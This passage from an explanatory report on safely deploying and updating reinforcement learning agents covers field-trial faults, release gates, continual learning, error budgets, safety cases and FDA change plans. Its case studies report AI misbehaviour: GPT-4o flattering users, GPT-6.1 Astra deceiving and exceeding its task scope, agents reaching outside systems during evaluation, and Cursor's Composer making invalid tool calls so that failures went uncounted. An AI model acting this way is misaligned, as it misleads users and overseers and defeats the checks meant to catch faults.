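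Before the trials, the teams listed possible faults and gave each a colour:

- **Red** faults harm participants' experience or ruin the data, and need immediate attention. An example is an agent that sends far too many prompts.
- **Yellow** faults prevent the agent from learning or from choosing actions with its latest policy.
- **Green** faults are gaps in the records that analysts need later, such as a crash that nobody has documented.

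The teams also planned fallbacks in advance. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's 70 days and saved it on the phone. The schedule used current data for that day and partly estimated data for the following two weeks. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If the app lost contact with the server, it followed the saved schedule. If the agent could not produce a schedule, the system sent every prompt with a 50% chance. The system stored faulty data but left it out of the next update. In MiWaves, the server sent a prompt with a 50% chance when the agent failed to choose, and the last working policy stayed in use when an update failed.

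A good fallback can lower a fault from red to yellow, because participants still receive prompts while engineers repair the agent. The table lists the main faults and what would probably have happened if nobody had noticed them.

| Fault | Colour | What the teams did | Likely result if unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: the server did not wait for all the schedules and sent some participants blank ones | Green | Staff saw that few people had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed it the next business day | No prompts for those people, and records of prompts that never arrived |
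| Oralytics: the agent crashed twice | Yellow | Phones used saved schedules until a restart the next day | Prompts based on ever older data, then on coin tosses |
| Oralytics: the agent lost its database three times | Yellow | The system tossed coins, and engineers restarted the database without finding the cause | Prompts no longer suited to the person |
| Oralytics: app data were missing or malformed | Yellow | The agent left them out of its updates, and engineers changed how it requested data | Learning from wrong or incomplete data |
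| MiWaves: the cloud computer ran out of memory twice | Red | Engineers added memory and a new alarm, which later sounded once | Repeated crashes, with no prompts for anyone |
| MiWaves: the agent did not know that staff had removed fraudulent participants | Yellow | Engineers corrected the list within a day | One person receiving the decision meant for another throughout the trial |
| MiWaves: the agent lost track of the time of day for some people who travelled across time zones | Yellow | Engineers added a time label within two business days | Morning decisions made as if it were evening |

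These faults all came from the software around the agent, not from a bad policy. A simulation of the policy alone would not include that software, so the trials support testing the whole system, including its connections, before launch.

The colour ratings are a less reliable guide to harm than they appear. The blank schedules deprived people of prompts, but the team classed the fault as green because the agent was working. The team rated the mix-up between participants yellow, but the same error in an agent that doses insulin could kill someone. A hospital should rank faults by how much they could harm a patient, whichever component causes them. It would also need a different fallback, such as the doctor's own dose, because choosing at random between two actions is acceptable only when both are safe.

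Detailed alerts took longer to build but saved time later. Oralytics had a single alert for any failed communication with the server, so engineers had to trace each cause by hand. MiWaves had separate alerts for faults such as a missing authorisation, which made repairs faster.

One MiWaves alarm may not have worked as described. It should have sounded whenever someone received prompts at more than 80% or less than 20% of decision points over a week. Trella and colleagues report that no unreasonable number of prompts was detected in either trial. But even if fair coin tosses had decided each prompt, the alarm should have sounded in about 1.3% of weeks, or about six times among 122 people over four weeks. Teams can test every alarm before launch by feeding it deliberately faulty data.

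Neither trial had a control group, so the study does not show that the prompts improved brushing or reduced cannabis use. Its monitoring covered technical failures but not distribution shift, so an agent with an outdated policy would not have triggered a yellow alarm if its data connections were working perfectly.

### A GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for personal advice.

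OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every check. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

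OpenAI's new model did well in offline tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the flattery then raises scores on a test based on those ratings. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on these ratings and noticed the change. A gate therefore needs a rule for when expert judgments conflict with the test results, such as requiring an investigation before release.

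OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring and the rollback stopped the problem, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's general users. The A/B test had already been a small release, so a slower release would have exposed fewer people only if someone had been looking for sycophancy.

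OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test results look good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a gate that held

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without asking for further directions. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala), it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one about staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other about reporting what it had done.

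In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block releases. In 2026, it stopped the release of a major model because of a poor result. The model's predecessor also gave the company a baseline for comparison. It had no such baseline for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

One cancelled release shows that the tests can stop a model, but not how many faults they miss. Cancelled releases, like failed field tests, may go unpublished. OpenAI confirmed this one after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

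Holding back a release does not remove all the risk, because developers run a model many times before deciding whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached outside systems during evaluation, so test environments need gates too.

### Waymo's cars in a construction closure

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in the rest of the country but kept operating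 on ordinary streets.

The failure occurred at the gate for returning to use after a repair. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, yet cars kept entering construction zones. A repair can work for the closures that prompted it and fail for others with different cones, signs or lane layouts. To test for this, engineers need closures they did not use when developing the repair.

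The regulator stopped the problem this time, and Waymo must show that its corrections work before the restriction ends. Meanwhile, the company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In effect, the cars have returned to the testing stage on freeways but keep full control on ordinary streets.

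Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

An agent can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault in one situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway closure, and cars there crash ten times as often as elsewhere. Total crashes would rise by only about 0.09%, too little to notice, while road workers would face ten times the usual danger. Operators therefore need to monitor risky situations separately, and to count entries into a closure as failures even when nobody is hurt.

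It is unclear how much these incidents reveal about reinforcement learning. Waymo researchers reported in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) that adding reinforcement learning to training based on imitating human drivers reduced failures by over 38% in the hardest simulated scenarios. But the company has published little about how much of the software in its cars comes from reinforcement learning. The incidents could equally have been caused by faults in cone detection, the cars' maps or a hand-written rule.

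## Updating an agent after deployment

When monitoring shows that an agent no longer suits its environment, its operators have to change it without losing the safety they have already established. They can keep the policy fixed during use, retraining it from time to time and testing each new version before release, or they can let the agent keep learning as it works. Behdin and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that many agents should never stop learning.

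### The case for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues consider agents that still receive a reward signal after deployment but cannot reach the best possible policy, because the world is too complex for their networks or training time. They exclude problems that a program can master completely, such as checkers. For other problems, they expect four kinds of change to make a fixed policy worse over time.

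| Source of change | Example | Possible equivalent for an insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Recommendations alter what users like | Smaller doses leave patients with higher glucose at the next decision |
| The environment | Seasons, ageing hardware | The hospital switches to a faster-acting insulin |
| The goals | New regulations or priorities | Doctors adopt a stricter glucose target |
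| New situations | Events that never occurred in training | A patient takes a drug that no training record includes |

To show how freezing a policy can hurt performance, researchers simulated a pendulum with a joint that slowly rusts. An agent had to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there, and it learned continuously for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On a pendulum that did not rust, later copies did as well as the learning agent. On the rusting one, the copies had not learned to push hard enough for the stiffer joint, so their performance fell while the learning agent stayed near its best. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

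The design of this experiment favours continual learning because the agent receives an accurate reward at every step and dropping the pendulum harms nobody. A fixed policy could also adapt to rust if it had an estimator that infers hidden properties from recent movements, like the one Iannotta and colleagues used for pushing boxes. Behdin and colleagues point out that such policies work only within the range of conditions they were trained on, but engineers can often make that range wide for a known process such as rust.

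Their main example from real use is Cursor Tab, a program that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

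$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the agent does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The learning method needs data from the current policy, so the company releases a new version and collects data for the next one every 1.5 to 2 hours. The model that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. But the company compared the new model with the old one, not with a policy trained once on the same amount of data, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from frequent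 updating.

Tab's developers also release separate versions, as in ordinary retraining, but much faster. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. The practical dispute is therefore about who decides when a policy changes and what checks a new version must pass before people depend on it.

### The case for fixed policies

Testers can run a fixed policy for months, list its failures and calculate how often it fails. At Tab's pace, an agent would go through 60 to 80 versions during a five-day trial like the one in Shanghai, so the result would not describe any single version. A fixed policy cannot be tested exhaustively in a hospital, where no two patients are alike, although advocates sometimes say it can. It does at least allow testers to complete the 3,000 failure-free episodes needed to rule out a failure rate of one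 in a thousand.

Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not safer, because they either deteriorate or need human intervention, and both carry risks. This is a good argument against leaving a policy unattended, but a much weaker one against a fixed policy that operators monitor and retrain, because human intervention is then a deliberate check. The delay before people intervene matters only if the environment changes faster than they can respond, and a fallback can cover part of that delay.

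They also cite research on safe reinforcement learning, including the shield for the hot-water tank and conservative Q-learning, as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. A shield can protect an agent while it learns, and conservative Q-learning works from fixed records. These methods make learning less dangerous, but they don't show that stopping learning is dangerous.

Reward signals cause more trouble because, after deployment, they may arrive late, go missing or be wrong. Suppose a glucose sensor begins to read 30 mg/dL too high. A fixed policy and a learning one will both give too much insulin. Once a nurse replaces the sensor, the fixed policy works as well as it did before, but the learning agent has trained on false rewards and may keep giving the wrong doses. Behdin and colleagues concede this and limit their position to agents with available and reliable rewards. This excludes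 much of medicine, where the most important outcomes may take years to appear.

The evidence from code completion is therefore hard to apply where errors injure people.

| | Cursor Tab | An agent that doses insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 400 million requests a day | About ten decisions per patient in a five-day trial |
| Feedback | Acceptance or rejection of each suggestion | Glucose within hours, complications after years |
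| Result of a bad action | A distracted programmer | A patient with dangerously low glucose |
| Human check | Every suggestion | Every dose, but only under supervised use |

Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours. A hospital group making 10,000 dosing decisions a day would need nine years to collect as many. Tab and Lyft's matching agent both learned in use, but with little risk to anyone's health. The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues is a closer parallel to high-stakes use, because it retrained every day and could have damaged equipment. Engineers set limits on what it could do and were available to revise them, so its results support daily retraining only when engineers supervise it.

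### What can go wrong in an update

A network that learns a new task may overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a safety-critical system, the forgotten skill may be the one that prevents accidents. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents on small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes, then adapted them to changed versions of those worlds. A common remedy for forgetting penalises changes to the parameters that mattered for the old task. The agents could still forget how to stay safe on that task, because a strong enough reward on the new task outweighs the penalty.

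Their own method works in three steps:

1. Engineers label the actions that could lead straight to an unsafe state, and a program lists the safe actions wherever a dangerous one exists.
2. The program calculates a range for each of the network's parameters, such that any policy within these ranges picks a safe action in all the listed states.
3. During later training, the program moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

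The agent then cannot forget the old safety rules, whatever it learns. The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may still be unsafe on the new one. The guarantee also requires a complete list of dangerous actions. The method for calculating the ranges gives looser results for deeper networks, which leaves the agent less room to learn. Anisimov and colleagues tested the approach only in grid worlds.

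An agent can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

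The same researchers tested PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated robot shaped like an ant. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode, although nothing in its environment had changed. A real robot acting 20 times a second would reach 3 million steps in less than two days and 20 million in less than 12, so a one-day field test would have shown only improvement.

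Most of the network's units had stopped responding by then. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the collapse by penalising large weights and randomly resetting a few little-used units during training. Training a new network from scratch also avoids the collapse. In another image test, a network that learned 100 classes in stages ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained on all of them at once. These results weaken the evidence from the rusting pendulum, because that agent used a linear model on fixed features, without the layers of units that went dormant in the ant's network.

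Performance can also drop when an agent that learned offline starts to learn online. Offline methods are pessimistic about actions that are rare in the records. If developers remove this pessimism so that the agent can explore, some of these actions will look better than they are, and the agent will discover the mistake by trying them on patients. If developers keep it, the agent explores little and learns slowly. Gazi and colleagues describe the same dilemma and find little systematic knowledge of how well the change from offline to online learning works when the population also changes. One approach keeps the new policy close to the recorded behaviour at first, but most of the evidence for such methods comes from simulated robots.

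Finally, an agent's actions determine which data it learns from. If an insulin agent stops giving high doses, it cannot learn that a new group of patients needs them. Cursor had a more troublesome version of this problem with Composer, a coding agent that it retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, so the failures never counted against it. Engineers then began counting invalid calls as failures.

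Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. Cursor tests every version before release, but it found this problem through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that each such trick amounts to a bug report, because real users notice it. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, but if patients transferred to intensive care dropped out of an insulin agent's data, its worst results would not count, and training could favour the doses that caused the transfers.

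### Four deployments of HeartSteps

HeartSteps, the app that suggests short walks, learns while in use, and people also redesign it. In its first deployment, the app sent suggestions at random and recorded how many steps people took in the next 30 minutes. Analysts used these data to estimate how much the suggestions helped and how that benefit changed over time.

The second and third deployments served people in the Northwest with mildly raised blood pressure. Both used a deliberately simple agent that learned separately for each person. A suggestion can prompt a walk now but cause irritation later, and one person's data are too few and too noisy to estimate the later effect. The designers therefore estimated long-term effects from everyone in the first deployment and added that estimate to the reward for immediate steps. According to Gazi and colleagues, this made learning more stable but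 probably introduced some bias, because people in the first deployment were healthier. The designers also used the first deployment to set the agent's starting assumptions and build a simulator for comparing designs.

The agent's probability of sending a suggestion was never close to 0 or 1. Suppose it learns to favor sending suggestions in the evening. If it sends them 99% of the time, 1,000 evenings include only about ten without a suggestion for comparison. If the probability is capped at 80%, they include about 200. The agent then takes the action it estimates to be worse on about 190 more evenings, but the next team can check whether its estimate was right. This is reasonable when the harm is a missed walk. For insulin, it would be acceptable only if the agent were choosing between doses that doctors consider equally safe.

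The fourth deployment moved to adults with obesity in the Southwest. To prepare for a fifth, the team has drawn diagrams of how suggestions, activity and engagement with the app affect one another. The diagrams help the researchers choose what the agent should observe and which short-term results to reward. They make such changes between deployments because altering the learning algorithm during a clinical trial could invalidate the results. Within a trial, the policy can change from day to day, but the rule for updating it stays fixed and can be tested in advance.

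HeartSteps is a good example of how to learn from one deployment to the next, but it is not evidence that each version was better than the last. The participants, technology and content changed along with the agent, so comparing step counts across deployments could not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### Error budgets over repeated updates

Each update produces a new policy, which has to pass the gate again. The risk of approving a bad policy grows with the number of updates, as it does when an algorithm tests many candidate policies on the same records. With a 5% error rate per test, 20 independent updates carry up to a 64% chance of at least one bad release.

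An error budget limits the total chance of a bad release over the agent's whole life. One simple way to spend a budget of δ is to allow the k-th test an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), almost all the terms cancel when added up:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right) < \delta$$

The table shows a budget of 5%. Its last column assumes a common type of bound, where the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate.

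| Update | Permitted error for this test | Total so far | Records needed, compared with one test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 0.17% | 4.2% | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 0.012% | 4.8% | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 5.0% | 5.6 times |

The amount of data required rises slowly, so even an agent with many updates can have a lifetime guarantee if it has enough data. Other schedules reserve more of the total allowed error for later tests. One in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) starts at almost the same error rate but allows a rate about ten times as high at the 1,000th test.

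The total stays within the budget even if the tests are dependent, but each test must be valid at its own level. Developers who used the last test's results to design the next candidate therefore need new test data or a correction for the reuse.

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) replace a deployed policy only when the lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance is above the upper bound on the old one's. With their settings, this gives at least 90% confidence at any one moment, which is easily mistaken for a guarantee over a long series of checks. In simulated searches with almost random clicks, the algorithm never updated the policy on two of three data sets and so missed improvements that riskier methods found. A version that compared simple averages instead of bounds was also safe in every experiment and often learned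 faster. That may justify dropping the bounds for a search engine, but a hospital would need a more reliable safeguard than a good record in simulation.

Repeated updates can gradually lower performance even when every test works correctly. For example, each new version of an insulin system may perform slightly worse than the last while staying within the permitted margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show that requiring an improvement in one measure does not prevent this. They simulated diagnostic software judged on sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated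 between versions. Every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates would lower both by 12.5 points if all of them passed.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor consistently allowed this decline. Feng and colleagues prevented it by comparing candidates with all previously approved versions and by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. When the window moves past an old test, that test's share of the error limit becomes available again, which keeps later tests from becoming impossibly strict. However, this limits errors only within each window, not over the software's whole life. In a simulation where proposals alternately improved and declined, the less strict comparison with the predecessor gave the best average performance.

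Updating less often also saves the budget. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) use past training runs to plan the update schedule in advance. For every pair of dates, they estimate the value of keeping one policy from the first date to the second and the chance that its replacement would be worse. They then compute the schedule with the highest value that keeps the expected number of harmful updates within a limit. The best wait between updates depends on how large each new version's improvement is relative to its random variation. If that ratio is halved, the wait should be about four times as long.

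On data from a large stroke trial, their schedules achieved more than fixed-interval updates did under the same estimated limit on harm. The method counts an update as harmful only if it lowers the average result, so a version that helped most patients but injured a few could pass. It also assumes that new versions improve on average and that the patient population stays the same.

### Improvement while the environment drifts

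Most safety tests assume that the future will resemble the recorded data. Suppose a candidate policy's score would have fallen steadily from 10 a year ago to 6 today, while the baseline scored 7 throughout. The candidate's average over the year is about 8, so it passes a test based on averages, even though it is now worse than the baseline and still declining.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIN, an algorithm that forecasts the performance of a candidate policy and a baseline policy to decide whether to switch to the candidate. SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have done in every past episode, then fits a curve to each series of estimates and extends it into the future. To measure the uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors, refits the curve and repeats this many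 times. SPIN replaces the baseline only if the lower bound of the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound of the baseline's.

The researchers tried the method on simulated diabetes patients whose sensitivity to insulin changed, and on a recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often the algorithms chose a policy worse than the baseline in the recommender task, where the target was at most 5%.

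| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignored drift was most dangerous when drift was slow. Fast drift made the results vary so much that few candidates passed, but under slow drift the test wrongly passed candidates with high confidence. This is a warning for operators who assume that gradual change is harmless. SPIN slightly exceeded the target, partly because its bounds are approximate when data is limited. It also reused test records, although Chandak and colleagues found that the resulting error was small compared with the error from ignoring drift.

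SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly, so a sudden switch to a faster-acting insulin would make its forecasts unreliable. It also assumes that the agent's actions do not cause the drift, so it does not cover changes caused by the agent, one of the four kinds of change in the argument for continual learning.

### Rollback and version records

Operators can limit the damage from a bad update if they are able to restore an earlier version. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping fallback policies for a learning agent that behaves unexpectedly. But they advise treating saved copies of a model as constantly evolving instead of as separate versions, which would make it hard to know what to restore. In a high-stakes setting, separate versions are worth the extra storage. Feng and colleagues propose comparing a candidate version with every approved predecessor, which also requires keeping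 those versions in working order.

Saving the policy alone is not enough to restore an earlier version of an agent. Suppose a hospital changes its glucose feed from mg/dL to mmol/L and updates the agent to match. A reading of 180 now arrives as 10. If the hospital restores the old policy without the old data feed, the policy will mistake this high reading for dangerously low glucose and withhold insulin. A complete record includes the input-processing software, the reward function, the safety filter and the test results, along with the training data that Trella and colleagues recommend saving.

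The operator also has to stop the agent from learning before restoring the old policy, and remove any faulty data. Otherwise, the next update may bring back the same fault.

An old version of an agent may no longer be safe. In the rusting-pendulum experiment, each frozen policy came from an agent that was coping well at the time, but the policy failed as the joint stiffened, so going back to an early one would have made things worse. Operators can keep the previous version running in the background, without letting it act, so that they notice when its choices no longer suit current conditions. If no earlier version is suitable, the agent should hand over to a fallback that does not depend on its training, such as the doctor's own dose.

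## Safety cases, standards and legal requirements

An operator who releases a new version of an agent usually has to convince outsiders, such as a regulator or hospital board, that it is safe. These outsiders cannot repeat every test, and test reports alone do not show them which result supports which claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly, and state the assumptions behind each step.

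For the Shanghai insulin agent, the main claim might be that supervised use harms patients no more often than doctors' own dosing does. Two smaller claims would be that the agent never recommends more than 40 units, which engineers can prove from its code, and that doctors catch its bad recommendations, which requires a trial to establish. If nobody has run that trial, a reader can see that the evidence is missing, however thorough the proof of the dose limit is.

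### AMLAS-RL and a delivery vehicle

Using AMLAS, a method from the University of York, developers build the safety case for a machine-learning component alongside the component itself. The method suits supervised learning, where engineers can inspect a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement learning agent produces much of its own data by acting, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they work.

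AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, has six stages. The running example is a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its load.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What sends the team back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements cover the vehicle's hazards | A hazard study and a description of the site | The requirements prove inadequate, or the range of conditions too broad |
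| 2. Requirements | An agent that meets its own requirements makes the vehicle safe | The agent controls the whole vehicle, so both sets of requirements are the same | Reward gaming reveals that a requirement was too vague |
| 3. Data | The simulator and plans cover the conditions of use | Random positions for every object, and reasons for choosing the simulator | Later tests expose situations that training neglected |
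| 4. Learning | The agent passes the developers' tests | 1,000 random trials | No candidate passes |
| 5. Verification | It passes the independent team's tests | 750 trials and a mathematical model built from 5,000 more | A requirement fails |
| 6. Deployment | The whole delivery system is safe with the agent in it | Tests of complete deliveries and a log of faults | The log reveals dangerous behaviour |

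The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
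| Verification, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The agent passed the developers' tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to stage 3 to revise all three plans. The example ends there, so the agent never reached stage 6.

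The independent tests worked as intended, but some of the evidence was too weak to support the claims. The limit of 20 timesteps applies to every mission, but the team measured an average, which can be under 20 even when some missions exceed it. An average above 20 does prove that at least one mission broke the limit. The vehicle also succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials, when it would have needed about 626 to show with 95% confidence that its true success rate exceeds the required 60%.

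Two formulas are also wrong as printed. The reward formula subtracts a negative number for a collision, which would give the vehicle 10 extra points for crashing. The formula for the mathematical check swaps the codes for a collision and a success, so it requires at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The vehicle's behaviour suggests the software was correct, but an outside reviewer would have to compare the written argument with the code to be sure.

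### Looking for hazards one subtask at a time

AMLAS-RL takes the safety requirements from the first stage as correct, so a hazard that nobody listed can pass through all six. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, offer a way to look for such hazards. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats accidents as failures of control and not just of parts. In ordinary STPA, engineers examine each control action in a diagram of the system. A neural network has no separate parts to put in such a diagram, so RL-STPA divides the task instead:

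1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the safety limits.
2. They train the agent on the whole task, then divide the task into subtasks for testing. A delivery drone's subtasks were takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.
3. For each subtask, they ask how an action could be unsafe. It could be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or wrong in strength or duration.
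4. They disturb the sensors, the motors and the surroundings to find out which conditions lead to failures.
5. They set operating limits, change the training and repeat the analysis.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that carries a parcel through a forest and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. In 20 flights past a single tree in still air, the drone always reached the other side. Its success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The drone usually failed because it steered too weakly or too strongly.

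The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, including winds up to 4.5 m/s, but their evidence does not support this. If the 95% success rate means 19 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 m of the tree, which their own analysis lists as a hazard.

Testing one disturbance at a time can also miss dangerous combinations, such as a gust of wind during a sensor delay. Testing the method's eight kinds of disturbance at five levels each would give 390,625 combinations, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 per combination, so engineers have to choose which combinations to test.

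The team added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for later work. The experiment therefore shows that the analysis can find a weakness, but doesn't show that repeating the analysis makes the drone safer. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) had noted in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that it was unclear how effective and general such extensions of STPA were, and an experiment on one simulated drone does not settle that question.

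These studies tested both methods only in simulation, though Imrie and colleagues plan to use a physical robot next. They also cite a safety case for an agent on the QCar, a small research car. The agent's developers applied three AMLAS stages after building it. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a more ambitious project, in which an agent manages aircraft in a digital copy of London's airspace based on data from more than 20 million flights. Its assurance case addresses whether people can understand the agent's decisions, which is only part of showing that those decisions are safe.

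### Change control plans for medical devices

A safety case applies to one version of an agent, so regulators have to decide which changes need a new review. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application.

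FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency wants to see. The current version, FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance, keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. For each, it states whether people or software will apply the change, how often, and whether every site will receive it.
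- **Modification protocol.** The maker fixes in advance how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the pass criteria.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Makers should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original guards against the gradual decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated. If a version fails the criteria and the change is at fault, the maker records the failure and does not release the version.

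The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves. It suggests that makers set limits on automatic changes and discuss them with the agency before applying. Changes to a plan itself generally need a new review.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan for this software allows the maker to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was too little data at first. If the maker follows the protocol, it can release the new version at the relevant sites. But if it has to evaluate the new version against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, the maker must submit a new application, even though the plan lists the retraining.

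Suppose the FDA had approved the Shanghai insulin agent for supervised hospital use, with a plan for retraining it. The guidance would probably have these consequences:

| Update | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent records, with the same inputs and the planned tests | No | The plan covers the change and the method |
| Retraining for patients with kidney disease, whom the approval already covers | No, if the plan lists it | It resembles the ventilator example |
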